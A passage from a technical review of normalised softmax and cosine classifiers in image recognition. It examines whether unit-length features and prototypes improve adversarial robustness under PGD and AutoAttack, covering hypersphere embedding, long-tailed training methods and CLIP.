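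Tramèr and colleagues write that the original evaluation had no adaptive attacks and relied on cross-entropy, but the 2019 paper describes attacks on the MMC loss in detail. Either way, MMC appeared robust almost entirely because the original attacks failed to find adversarial examples that existed. MMC trained the network to place images as far from the decision boundaries as an arrangement of ten classes allows, but small pixel changes still moved nearly all of them across a boundary.

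### Neural collapse and unit-length vectors

MMC imposes an arrangement that ordinary classifiers approach without being told to. If training continues long after a network classifies all its training images correctly, its last layer tends towards four properties together known as neural collapse:

- **NC1:** all feature vectors of a class converge to their mean.
- **NC2:** the class means, measured from their overall average, form a simplex.
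- **NC3:** each class prototype points in the same direction as its class mean.
- **NC4:** the biases become equal.

The classifier then chooses the class with the nearest mean.

Unit norms should help a network reach the collapsed simplex because, for balanced classes and enough dimensions, they make it the only optimum. Longer features can no longer lower the loss. Koromilas and colleagues also rely on a 2022 proof by Yaras and colleagues that, on the sphere, every stationary point of the loss other than the global minima has a downhill direction, so gradient descent has no worse local minimum to get trapped in. Like the theorems by Zhou and colleagues, the proof treats the feature vectors as free variables. A large scale can still slow the descent.

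Koromilas and colleagues treat the normalised softmax as a method of learning prototypes, and borrow two ideas from contrastive learning, which trains a network by comparing images with one another. A normalised softmax compares one image with K prototypes. Their first loss, NTCE (normalised temperature-scaled cross-entropy), reverses this and compares one prototype with all the images in a training batch:

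L_i = −log [ exp(s ŵ_y·u_i) / Σ_j exp(s ŵ_y·u_j) ]

Here u_i is the unit feature vector of image i, y is its class, and j runs over the batch. A batch of 512 images gives each prototype hundreds of images to move away from, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has only nine wrong prototypes to move away from. But the sum also includes the other images of class y, so the loss pushes them away from their own prototype. The second loss, NONL (negatives-only normalisation loss), leaves every image of class y out of the sum.

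Both losses have the same optimum as the normalised softmax. The table compares them with standard cross-entropy, NormFace, and a method that fixes the prototypes in a simplex. "Spread" is the effective number of directions that the CIFAR-100 class means occupy, which is 99 for a perfect simplex. The last column is the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, a copy of the ImageNet test images with 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage. Errors are relative to an older network's, and lower is better.

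| Loss | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy | Spread | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cross-entropy | 72.1% | 75.4% | 57.1 | 80.1 |
| Fixed simplex prototypes | 72.1% | 75.4% | 94.8 | 79.2 |
| NormFace | 72.4% | 76.4% | 96.2 | 77.8 |
| NTCE | 72.9% | 76.7% | 99.0 | 77.6 |
| NONL | 73.6% | 76.5% | 99.0 | 77.8 |

Normalisation changed the geometry far more than the accuracy. Over five CIFAR-100 runs, NormFace averaged 72.32% and standard cross-entropy 72.16%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. NONL's 73.38% is a clearer gain. Each ImageNet figure is the best of three batch sizes. At the smallest, 2,048 images, NormFace was only 0.2 points above standard cross-entropy and NONL was 0.4 points below it.

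Compared with standard cross-entropy, the three normalised losses reduced the error on clean images by about 6% and the corruption error on ImageNet-C by about 3%. The networks may therefore do better on corrupted images mainly because they classify images better in general.

Koromilas and colleagues cite earlier work that links collapse to adversarial robustness, but they report no adversarial attacks. ImageNet-C results can't substitute for attack results, because the benchmark applies the same corruptions to every model, while an attacker picks the worst change for each one. Ghose and colleagues found that random noise barely affected the ImageNet networks they tested, while PGD at the same perturbation limit reduced the networks' accuracy to almost zero.

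The NTCE and NONL networks should be straightforward to attack. Both are cosine classifiers at test time, so an attacker can use cross-entropy on scaled cosines and ignore the other images in the training loss. Koromilas and colleagues recommend temperatures from 0.07 to 0.2, which correspond to scales of 5 to 14. At those scales, 32-bit rounding would not stall PGD on a ten-class problem.

### Collapsed networks under attack

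Su and colleagues trained standard-softmax networks until their features collapsed, and PGD still removed nearly all their accuracy. This is the best evidence on whether collapse protects a network. The attack succeeded even though a perfect ten-class simplex puts every feature vector 48° from the nearest boundary, and no arrangement can give all ten classes a larger angle.

Su and colleagues found that small attacks destroy the simplex at the last layer, whereas earlier layers keep a reliable simplex even for attacked images. The damage therefore builds up across the layers. This is consistent with the split of the input gradient into a last-layer part and the Jacobian J, since collapse describes where the clean features are but does not limit J.

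They also found neural collapse in networks trained to resist attacks, so it can't be what separates robust networks from vulnerable ones. A normalised softmax could still lead the earlier layers to learn a smaller ∂u/∂x, but that would be a separate effect and would not show up in the spread of the prototypes or the tightness of the clusters.

### The 2026 case for distance-based heads

Wang makes a new claim that the last layer of a classifier, called the head, can by itself make the classifier robust. Wang compared two ResNet-34 networks trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples, one with the usual linear head and one with a head that scores class k by the negative distance −‖z − w_k‖. Under APGD, the improved PGD from AutoAttack, Wang reports that the linear network's accuracy can collapse at a minimal ℓ∞ perturbation while the distance network stays highly accurate.

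Wang groups cosine heads with linear ones, based on evidence about clean accuracy. A nearest-centroid classifier using cosines of normalised features reached 77.31% on ImageNet with one centroid per class, close to the linear head's 77.52%, while a similar classifier based on ordinary distances did much worse than a linear head on CIFAR-100. On this view, a normalised softmax should be as vulnerable to adversarial attack as a standard one.

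That creates a puzzle, because on the unit sphere the nearest prototype is always the one with the largest cosine. If distance heads were robust because of how they decide, cosine heads on unit vectors would be too. The puzzle extends beyond the sphere. For any lengths,

‖z − w_k‖² = ‖z‖² − 2( w_k·z − ½‖w_k‖² )

The term ‖z‖² is the same for every class, so the nearest prototype belongs to the class with the largest w_k·z − ½‖w_k‖². This is a linear head with weights w_k and biases −½‖w_k‖². Every distance head therefore has a corresponding linear head that gives the same label to every image, adversarial or not. Pang and colleagues used the same algebra in reverse to write the standard softmax in terms of distances.

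The gap must therefore come from what the two networks learned or from the attack, not from classifying by distance.

The two networks have different losses, so their features and prototypes can end up with different lengths and angles. On ImageNet, Wang found that features were on average 74.3° from their own prototype and 101.3° from the others with a distance head, compared with 66.8° and 90.0° with a linear head. The cosines of the two angles differ by 0.47 with the distance head and 0.39 with the linear head. This gives the distance head a mild advantage, though an uncertain one because its boundaries need not pass through the origin. The advantage seems too small to explain why accuracy collapses in one network and stays high in the other. Longer features would explain the gap only if the network's sensitivity to pixels had grown by less than the features had.

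Two logits from a distance head can't differ by more than the distance between their prototypes. If all the vectors have length one and form a ten-class simplex, the largest possible difference is 1.49, and cross-entropy spreads the attack over many wrong classes. If training makes the vectors long, the difference can exceed 104, at which point the gradient rounds to zero. Either problem could affect the comparison, depending on the vectors' lengths.

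**An indirect gradient.** The square root in ‖z − w_k‖ creates another obstacle. The gradient of a distance is a unit vector, however short the distance. With one rival j, the attack on cross-entropy moves z in the direction

(z − w_y)/‖z − w_y‖ − (z − w_j)/‖z − w_j‖

The second term, including its minus sign, points towards the rival prototype. The first points away from the correct prototype, along z's offset from it. When z is close to the correct prototype, the direction of this offset is nearly arbitrary, and in a high-dimensional space it is usually almost at right angles to the direction of the rival. The attack's first step in feature space is then about 45° away from the direct route to the rival. With squared distances, the same calculation gives 2(w_j − w_y), which points exactly along the direct route.

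One version of APGD uses the DLR loss, which removes the effect of scale but not the other obstacle. Wang says the opening comparison used APGD but doesn't name the loss. Wang tested the paper's main method, which adds prototypes computed from each batch of images, more carefully. These tests attacked two substitute models and added Square Attack, because Wang had found that an early version's apparent robustness came entirely from masking. They used a quarter of the CIFAR test images, 40 attack steps instead of 100, and no FAB, and they covered adversarially trained networks. The clean-trained comparison needs at least as much care, because the accuracy of MMC, another distance-based classifier trained on clean images, fell from 24% to under 0.5% under an attack suited to it.

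### Tests that would explain the gap

The linear twin changes only the attacker's gradient, which allows a controlled experiment. The table lists tests for a trained distance network.

| Test | What a large drop in accuracy would mean |
|---|---|
| Attack the distance logits multiplied by several constants | The scale was hiding adversarial examples |
| Run the same attacks on the linear twin, also at several scales | The form of the distance logits was hiding them |
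| Maximise ‖z − w_y‖² − ‖z − w_t‖² for each wrong class t | Cross-entropy was taking an indirect route or spreading its effort |
| Run Square Attack | The gradient itself was misleading |

An adversarial example found on the twin is also one for the distance network, so the lowest accuracy from any test applies to both. If much of the gap remains after all four tests, distance training has probably made the earlier layers less sensitive. Retraining four networks with the same architecture would then show whether the lengths of the features and prototypes matter. Two would use linear or cosine logits and two would use distance logits, and one network in each pair would have unit-length features and prototypes. The two unit-length networks would choose classes by the same rule, so they could differ only in how their losses shaped the features. The unit-length cosine network is a normalised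 softmax, so the experiment would also supply the missing AutoAttack result for a normalised softmax trained on clean data.

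## Adversarial training with a normalised softmax

Adversarial training already gives a network some real robustness, and Pang and colleagues designed hypersphere embedding (HE) to add to it. HE normalises the features and prototypes in both the loss that the attack maximises and the loss that training minimises. The training loss also has a CosFace margin m and a scale s, set to 0.2 and 15 on CIFAR-10. The attack loss has neither, so it is a normalised softmax with s = 1. This difference matters a great deal when judging the results.

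The same change works in other kinds of adversarial training. Pang and colleagues applied it to PGD-AT (the standard PGD method of Mądry and colleagues), TRADES and adversarial logit pairing (ALP). HE adds almost no training time. FastAT, which uses single-step attacks, took 11.48 minutes with HE and 11.38 without.

### Hard examples and class bias

Pang and colleagues expect normalisation to help the attack, as described earlier, but also to change what the network learns from the attack's output. Let ω stand for the weights of the layers that compute z. With a standard softmax, a training step moves ω in the direction

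−∇_ω L = Σ_{j≠y} p_j ‖w_y − w_j‖ ( cos φ_j ∇_ω‖z‖ + ‖z‖ ∇_ω cos φ_j )

where φ_j is the angle between z and w_y − w_j. The first term in the brackets changes the length of z and the second turns it. Pang and colleagues argue that the network wastes effort on lengthening the features of easy images, and so neglects the hard ones. In adversarial training, the hard images are mostly the adversarial examples. Normalising the features removes the first term and the factor ‖z‖ in the second. An easy image then has little left to gain once its angle is good, and the hard images supply most of the gradient.

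The argument about wasted effort is sound, but the claim about neglect is weaker. In a standard softmax, p_j also shrinks as an easy image's features get longer. In the two-class example with z = (4, 3), the factor p_j‖z‖ that multiplies the turning term is 1.35. Stretching z to four times its length reduces the factor to 0.36. If the correct class is class 2, the input is misclassified, and the same stretch raises the factor from 3.7 to 19.6. Misclassified inputs therefore still affect training with a standard softmax, though those with long features get most of the weight.

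The case for equal prototype lengths starts from the gradient for a single prototype:

−∇_{w_k} L = Σ_{x in class k} z − Σ_{all x} p_k z

Each image of class k pulls w_k towards its own feature vector with weight 1 − p_k, and each image of another class pushes w_k away with weight p_k. Untargeted attacks turn dogs into cats far more often than into aeroplanes, so the wrong predictions in adversarial training are unbalanced even when the dataset is balanced. An adversarial image of a dog has a low true-class probability p_y and a feature vector on the cat side of the boundary, so it pulls the dog prototype towards the cat prototype with nearly full weight, changing both its length and direction. Pang and colleagues think that this makes the prototypes oscillate during training. Fixing the prototypes' lengths stops the changes in length and prevents any class from gaining an advantage through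 a longer prototype, but the prototypes can still change direction.

### Using angles instead of cosines

HE has a weakness on the hardest examples because the slope of cos φ, which is −sin φ, is steepest at 90°, on the decision boundary. An adversarial example at 150°, far on the wrong side, gets only half as much weight from the slope as one on the boundary. Pang and colleagues' modified version, m-HE, replaces each logit cos θ_k with −θ_k, so that the slope is the same at every angle.

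The table shows clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10. The attack took 50 steps for FastAT and FreeAT and 20 for the others.

| Training method | Without HE | With HE | With m-HE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastAT | 83.80% / 46.40% | 82.58% / 52.55% | 83.14% / 53.49% |
| FreeAT | 77.21% / 46.14% | 76.85% / 50.98% | 77.59% / 51.85% |
| PGD-AT | 86.75% / 53.97% | 86.19% / 59.36% | 86.25% / 59.90% |
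| ALP | 87.18% / 52.29% | 89.91% / 57.69% | 89.23% / 57.09% |
| TRADES | 84.62% / 56.48% | 84.88% / 62.02% | 84.30% / 61.83% |

m-HE did slightly better than HE in the three methods that train only on adversarial examples, and slightly worse in the two that also train on clean images. The differences between HE and m-HE are all below one point, and another attack can reverse them. Under DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary, PGD-AT kept 61.56% with HE and 59.47% with m-HE.

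Using angles may also make PGD less effective, as using distances does in a distance-based head. Near the correct prototype, the part of the gradient that moves the features away from that prototype is large but points in a nearly arbitrary direction. With cosines, this part shrinks to zero near the prototype, leaving the part that moves the features towards the competing prototype. Some of m-HE's small advantage over HE could therefore come from PGD following a poor direction. Pang and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on m-HE.

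### Which part of HE matters

Pang and colleagues trained PGD-AT networks with different parts of HE and attacked them with 20-step PGD.

| Normalised | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.75% | 53.97% |
| Features only | 86.43% | 54.46% |
| Prototypes only | 87.28% | 53.93% |
| Both | 86.20% | 58.95% |
| Both, with the margin | 86.19% | 59.36% |

Neither kind of normalisation helps much alone, but together they add five points. This could mean that the network learns better angles only when both lengths are fixed. Earlier theory supports this explanation, since if either length is free, the loss can fall while the prototypes stay close together.

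But the five-point gain may instead come from a weaker attack. When only the features or only the prototypes have unit length, the length of the other can grow and scale the logits in both training and the attack. When both have unit length, the attack's logits lie between −1 and 1, and the gain appears only in this case. Running AutoAttack on all five networks would show which explanation is right.

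The next two tables show how the margin and the scale affect TRADES with HE. The first varies the margin at s = 15.

| Margin m | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.53% | 85.00% | 84.88% | 82.99% | 78.05% | 74.71% |
| PGD-20 | 60.35% | 61.13% | 62.02% | 61.54% | 58.05% | 56.27% |

The second varies the scale at m = 0.2.

| Scale s | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
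|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.34% | 85.70% | 85.30% | 84.88% | 77.67% |
| PGD-20 | 50.33% | 58.75% | 60.17% | 62.02% | 57.51% |

Pang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. The results fit that description for scales from 1 to 15, but at s = 20 both accuracies fall, and a margin of 0.1 improves both. A moderate margin raises PGD accuracy by 1.7 points for TRADES and 0.4 points for PGD-AT. Choosing s by PGD accuracy is risky, because Xu and colleagues found that accuracy under AutoAttack can be higher at a smaller s.

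### One comparison under stronger attacks

The table below compares PGD-AT with and without HE on CIFAR-10, using a WRN-34-10 and ε = 0.031. In the rows marked "adaptive", Pang and colleagues attacked the HE network through its full training loss, with s = 15 and m = 0.2. PGD-AT alone has neither setting, so its figures in those rows are from ordinary PGD.

| Attack | PGD-AT | PGD-AT with HE | Lead of HE |
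|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 53.97% | 59.36% | 5.39 |
| PGD-20, adaptive | 53.97% | 55.25% | 1.28 |
| PGD-500 | 51.63% | 57.59% | 5.96 |
| PGD-500, adaptive | 51.63% | 52.54% | 0.91 |
| Feature attack | 52.38% | 52.88% | 0.50 |
| FAB | 51.23% | 54.45% | 3.22 |

Including the scale and margin in the attack removed more than three quarters of HE's lead. Twenty steps of this adaptive attack lowered accuracy more than 500 steps of the ordinary one, so slow convergence alone does not explain the ordinary attack's weakness. Because a CosFace margin does not change the direction of a PGD step, the difference must come from the scale.

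The drop probably occurs because PGD fails at small scales, moving inputs toward an average of the wrong classes instead of the nearest one. This is an inference, because Pang and colleagues did not measure the direction of their attacks, but experiments on other networks support it. In *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021) multiplied the logits of an adversarially trained network by different constants. Accuracy under PGD was lowest near the original scale and rose at smaller and larger scales, while accuracy under AutoAttack stayed the same. They call the failure at small scales "direction averaging".

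The training attack also uses s = 1. A network trained with HE may therefore resist a diffuse attack better than a focused one, and would then score well on the standard PGD test for that reason. Pang and colleagues did not try training with s = 15 in the attack or with the C&W loss, either of which might give a better network.

Pang and colleagues ran AutoAttack on networks trained with HE, and it left 53.16% accuracy on a WRN-34-10 and 53.74% on the larger WRN-34-20. The larger network's result was the best reported at the time, in 2020, for training without extra data. These figures can't be added to the table because Pang and colleagues trained the networks with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, chosen for the benchmark, and gave no AutoAttack figure for PGD-AT. The 53.16% under AutoAttack is even higher than the 52.54% that adaptive PGD-500 left on the earlier network, which suggests how much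 the change in training mattered.

HE leads by 3.22 points under FAB, which is unaffected by scale, but adaptive PGD-500 found adversarial examples for the HE network that FAB missed. A fairer comparison uses each network's lowest accuracy under any attack in the paper. For PGD-AT, this is 51.23% without HE and 52.54% with it; for TRADES, 53.58% and 53.50%; and for ALP, 49.55% and 48.64%. On this measure, HE improved PGD-AT by 1.3 points, left TRADES almost unchanged and reduced ALP's accuracy by 0.9 points, even though Pang and colleagues reported no adaptive attack for the last two.

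Black-box attacks also cast doubt on the five-point gain. After 80 steps of SPSA, adding HE changed accuracy from 65.67% to 65.97% for PGD-AT and from 65.14% to 63.89% for ALP. These attacks are much weaker than PGD, but a real gain of that size should still have shown up in the results.

The largest gains in the paper are on ImageNet, where HE raised the accuracy of a FreeAT-trained ResNet-50 from 31.39% to 39.85% under 50-step PGD at ε = 4/255. They are also the hardest to trust, because the attack is spread over 999 wrong classes. If one of these has a cosine of 0.3 and the rest are near zero, it gets about 0.1% of the wrong-class weight in the attack at s = 1, and only 2% at s = 10, the scale Pang and colleagues used in training on ImageNet. An adaptive attack with the training scale would therefore still be spread over many classes. A fair test needs a loss that targets individual classes,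 but the paper reports only ordinary PGD for these networks.

### HE under AutoAttack

Later papers ran AutoAttack on networks with and without HE. Fakorede and colleagues found no benefit. PGD-AT scored 51.80% without HE and 51.65% with it on CIFAR-10, and 23.89% and 23.55% on CIFAR-100. Some of their figures for the comparison methods, including the clean and PGD-20 accuracy of PGD-AT with HE, match those of Pang and colleagues to the last digit. They may therefore have copied those figures and combined them with AutoAttack results from other networks.

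In *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 with every method themselves, using the same schedule and weight decay. Wu and colleagues included HE in their tests on CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT, imbalanced versions of the two datasets. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding HE.

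| Comparison | Dataset | Change under PGD-20 | Change under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakorede and colleagues, PGD-AT | CIFAR-10 | +3.40 | −0.15 |
| Fakorede and colleagues, TRADES | CIFAR-10 | +4.86 | −0.95 |
| Fakorede and colleagues, PGD-AT | CIFAR-100 | +2.91 | −0.34 |
| Fakorede and colleagues, TRADES | CIFAR-100 | +2.75 | −0.55 |
| Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues, PGD-AT | CIFAR-10 | −1.98 | −0.91 |
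| Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues, PGD-AT | CIFAR-100 | +0.18 | +0.75 |
| Wu and colleagues, PGD-AT | CIFAR-10-LT | +2.43 | +0.30 |
| Wu and colleagues, PGD-AT | CIFAR-100-LT | +2.30 | +1.34 |

On average, HE added 2.1 points under PGD and nothing under AutoAttack. Xu and colleagues' result for TRADES, a drop of 0.2 points under AutoAttack, is consistent with this. The three gains under AutoAttack came from data that is imbalanced or has 100 classes, but the pattern is weak because Fakorede and colleagues found two drops on CIFAR-100. In Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues' tests, HE had no special advantage under PGD, possibly because their PGD attack kept the training scale.

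Corrupted images provide a check that doesn't depend on gradients. In Pang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C, HE changed PGD-AT's accuracy from 77.23% to 77.29% and ALP's from 77.73% to 80.55%. It also raised ALP's clean accuracy by almost as much. In Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues' tests, HE lowered PGD-AT's accuracy from 76.16% to 73.20% on corrupted images and by 3.5 points on clean ones. In both papers, accuracy on corrupted images mostly followed accuracy on clean images.

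### Angular-AT

Fakorede and colleagues thought that HE made too little use of the angles, because it borrowed its training losses from methods designed for standard classifiers. Their Angular-AT keeps s = 15, drops the margin and adds two terms to the loss. One is the squared angle between an adversarial example's feature vector and its correct prototype, with a weight of 0.55:

L_compact = θ_y²

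The other, with a weight of 0.48, is each prototype's cosine with its nearest neighbour, averaged over the K classes:

L_separate = (1/K) Σ_i max_{j≠i} ŵ_i·ŵ_j

The derivative of θ_y² is 2θ_y, so the gradient of L_compact is largest for the examples that an attack has moved furthest from their class prototypes. m-HE was also meant to give these examples the most weight. Unlike cross-entropy, L_compact still has a substantial effect on θ_y when p_y is already close to one. L_separate spreads the prototypes over the sphere. With ten classes, the simplex arrangement minimises it.

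The table shows the effect of each term for a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10.

| Loss | PGD-500 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised softmax | 62.34% | 53.91% | 50.97% |
| With L_compact | 61.52% | 56.85% | 53.10% |
| With L_separate | 63.37% | 55.06% | 51.15% |
| With both | 63.28% | 56.35% | 52.69% |

L_compact raised accuracy by 2.1 points under AutoAttack and lowered it by 0.8 under PGD. Accuracy is far lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, so PGD accuracy is a poor measure of these networks' robustness. Fakorede and colleagues treat the drop under PGD as a drawback and credit L_separate with offsetting it. Under AutoAttack, however, L_separate alone raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which is within the variation between training runs, and adding it to L_compact lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. The version of Angular-AT with the highest AutoAttack accuracy therefore uses L_compact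 without L_separate.

PGD-500 missed adversarial examples for 8 to 12% of all test images in every row. L_compact reduced this share and L_separate increased it. Spreading the prototypes more evenly makes the wrong classes' scores more similar, and cross-entropy PGD concentrates least on any one wrong class when their scores are similar. That may be why L_separate looked better under PGD than under AutoAttack.

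The full Angular-AT scored 52.69% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, above PGD-AT (51.80%) but below TRADES with a standard softmax (53.06%). On CIFAR-100 it scored 25.32%, ahead of both PGD-AT and TRADES, which scored 24.65%. The gains are modest and come from pulling adversarial features towards their prototypes. Without that pull, the normalised softmax scored below PGD-AT on CIFAR-10.

### Cosine classifiers for imbalanced data

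Equal prototype lengths should matter more when some classes have many more training images than others. Real-world datasets are often long-tailed, with a few common "head" classes and many rare "tail" classes. Wu and colleagues built CIFAR-10-LT by removing images until the largest class had 50 times as many as the smallest. In a linear classifier trained on such data, rarer classes tend to have shorter prototypes, which shifts the decision boundaries against them.

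*Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports that accuracy on the rare class in simple two-class models fell as class imbalance grew, and that adversarial training made the robust errors worse.

Wu and colleagues' method, RoBal, combines a cosine classifier with corrections for class size. If n_k is the number of training images in class k, the logits during training are

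a_k = s cos θ_k + τ log n_k

where τ sets the strength of the correction. This is the balanced softmax loss, applied to cosines. The added term favours the common classes during training, so the network has to give rare classes higher cosines to compensate. At test time the term disappears and the higher cosines remain. RoBal also gives common classes a larger margin, so that the correction doesn't leave them too loosely grouped, and adds a TRADES penalty. Unlike a strict normalised softmax, it therefore has a bias during training, though one fixed by the class sizes. A variant drops that bias and subtracts a similar one at test time instead.

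Wu and colleagues first tested the pieces separately. The last row shows the version of RoBal that they tuned for robustness.

| Classifier, with adversarial training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Clean minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 62.33% | 29.30% | 28.15% | 34.18 |
| Cosine | 56.59% | 29.38% | 27.23% | 29.36 |
| Cosine with margin | 58.47% | 31.73% | 28.45% | 30.02 |
| Linear, balanced softmax | 74.46% | 32.45% | 30.55% | 43.91 |
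| RoBal | 74.51% | 33.87% | 32.04% | 42.47 |

They chose a cosine classifier for its smaller gap between clean and robust accuracy (last column), which they read as a measure of how many correctly classified images lie too close to a boundary. But the gap is smaller only because the classifier gets fewer clean images right. It lost 5.7 points of clean accuracy and 0.9 points of robust accuracy. A smaller gap of this kind benefits neither an attacker nor the user.

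Wu and colleagues' second argument is that attacks fool the classifier partly by rescaling its features. On a linear classifier, successful attacks had usually lengthened the feature vector by more than failed ones had. But the input gradient suggests that the extra length results from success rather than causing it, because the gradient's radial part pushes towards a longer z only once the image has crossed the boundary. Successful attacks take their remaining steps on the far side, so they end with longer vectors even if the lengthening did nothing to change the label.

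Li, Xu and Zhang (2023), in *Alleviating the Effect of Data Imbalance on Adversarial Training*, showed that part of RoBal's robustness was an artefact of the attack. They multiplied RoBal's logits by 10 while generating adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance of 50, this lowered accuracy under PGD-20 from 38.46% to 33.54%, and accuracy fell by about five points at the other three imbalances. In the same setting, accuracy under AutoAttack was 31.14% for RoBal and 31.15% for a linear classifier trained with the balanced softmax.

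They attribute the weakness to vanishing gradients, since normalisation makes the gradient smaller. But PGD ignores the gradient's size, and cosines without a large scale cannot push p_y to one. Direction averaging is a more plausible explanation, because multiplying the logits by 10 concentrates the attack on the nearest rival class. The drop is also the most direct support for the explanation of HE's adaptive result, since RoBal's classifier is normalised in nearly the same way.

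Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, rebuilt RoBal one component at a time on a ResNet-18.

| Components | Clean | PGD | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 54.91% | 28.05% | 28.28% | 26.75% |
| + balanced softmax | 70.21% | 31.91% | 31.45% | 29.48% |
| + cosine classifier | 71.99% | 34.73% | 30.27% | 28.43% |
| + TRADES penalty | 69.31% | 34.87% | 30.19% | 28.64% |
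| + class-aware margin (RoBal) | 70.34% | 35.93% | 31.05% | 29.54% |

The cosine classifier raised accuracy by 2.8 points under PGD and lowered it by 1.0 under AutoAttack. This is the clearest test of normalisation in adversarial training, because the two models differed only in the last layer. The complete RoBal beat the balanced softmax alone by 0.06 points and took almost twice as long to train, so Yue and colleagues kept only the balanced softmax. On a larger network, the balanced softmax with data augmentation was 6.66 points more accurate than RoBal under AutoAttack, a far bigger effect than any change to the last layer.

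Later methods have also mostly focused on things other than the cosine classifier. Li and colleagues' method, REAT, steers training attacks towards rare classes and enlarges the region of feature space they occupy. *TAET* (2025) splits training into two stages. In *Taming the Long Tail*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) adjust the perturbation limit during training, with larger limits for rare classes. They too name the balanced softmax as the main source of RoBal's gains.

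*Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (Xian, Yang and Yu, 2026) introduces MCAT, which uses a softer form of the geometry. MCAT adds a penalty that pulls the prototypes towards equal lengths and equal angles, instead of normalising them. It also keeps the training attack close to the features of real images. Xian and colleagues report higher AutoAttack accuracy than earlier methods, including RoBal, at an imbalance of 100.

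Their main theorem is too broad, though. They assume unit features that move by at most Lε under an attack of size ε. According to the theorem, no attack can change a label if ε is below sin(θ_min/2)/L, where θ_min is the smallest angle between two prototypes. But sin(θ_min/2) is the distance from a unit prototype to its nearest boundary, so the result holds for a feature vector that lies exactly on its prototype. A feature vector next to a boundary can cross it after a tiny change, however far apart the prototypes are. A corollary in the same paper avoids the problem by using each image's own lead over the runner-up class.

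### One set of prototypes as weights and anchors

Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues keep the prototypes at a fixed length but let the length of the features vary. In their method, Adv-DPNP, each class has one vector c_k of length α = 40, which serves both as the class's weight vector and as a target point for its features. The logits are

a_k = c_k·z / α = ‖z‖ cos θ_k

The classifier is a softmax with normalised prototypes and no bias. A second term in the loss, ½λ‖z − c_y‖², pulls each feature vector z towards its target c_y. As in the MMC loss, this affects both length and angle, so the features tend towards a common length without a normalisation step. A third term pushes each prototype away from its nearest neighbour, and a fourth, as in TRADES, keeps the predictions for clean and adversarial images similar.

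Training updates the prototypes only on clean images, while adversarial examples still update the earlier layers. This is a more direct remedy than fixing vector lengths for the oscillation that Pang and colleagues described, because an adversarial image of a dog can no longer pull the dog prototype towards the cat class.

The next table shows results for a ResNet-18, with the smallest angle between any two prototypes.

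| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | Smallest angle | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack | Smallest angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 83.78% | 48.20% | 64.9° | 57.91% | 24.98% | 53.0° |
| PGD-AT with HE | 80.28% | 47.29% | 73.2° | 57.11% | 25.73% | 60.0° |
| TRADES | 81.38% | 49.00% | 74.1° | 57.99% | 25.06% | 59.5° |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.63% | 49.18% | 94.5° | 59.77% | 25.39% | 89.5° |

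Adv-DPNP's main advantage is clean accuracy, which is 3.3 points higher than that of TRADES on CIFAR-10, with almost the same robust accuracy. To check for gradient masking, Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 500, which lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 53.33% to 52.45%. Attacking the method's full training loss instead of cross-entropy changed accuracy by 0.3 points. These checks show that PGD had converged, but it still missed some adversarial examples, since accuracy under AutoAttack was about three points lower than under the longest PGD run.

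The spread of the prototypes is a poor predictor of robustness. On CIFAR-10, Adv-DPNP's prototypes are close to the ideal 96.4° apart, about 30° more than PGD-AT's, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is only one percentage point higher. On CIFAR-100, HE has higher robust accuracy than Adv-DPNP, although the smallest angle between its prototypes is 30° smaller.

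## Zero-shot image-text models as normalised softmax classifiers

CLIP, which represents images and texts in a shared space, is a normalised softmax classifier trained on far more data than the networks in the previous sections. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with a text. It can sort images into classes that nobody specified during training, a task called zero-shot classification. Its training included no adversarial examples, so it is a good test of whether unit-norm prototypes protect a classifier trained on plenty of data.

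### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks whose outputs have the same number of entries. Classification takes four steps:

1. Write a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a dog."
2. Run each sentence through the text encoder and divide the output by its length. The result is the class prototype ŵ_k.
3. Run the image through the image encoder and divide the output by its length. The result is u.
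4. Multiply each cosine u·ŵ_k by the scale s and apply the softmax.

Radford and colleagues describe this last layer as a linear classifier with normalised inputs, normalised weights, no bias and a temperature. It uses no margin. The text encoder produces the weights, so adding a class requires only its name. On ImageNet, averaging the text vectors of 80 sentences per class raised accuracy by 3.5 points over using a single sentence. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50 without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

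Each training batch contains 32,768 image-text pairs. A normalised softmax over all the texts in the batch matches each image to its text. A second softmax, over all the images, matches each text to its image, much as the NTCE loss compares one prototype with a whole batch of images.

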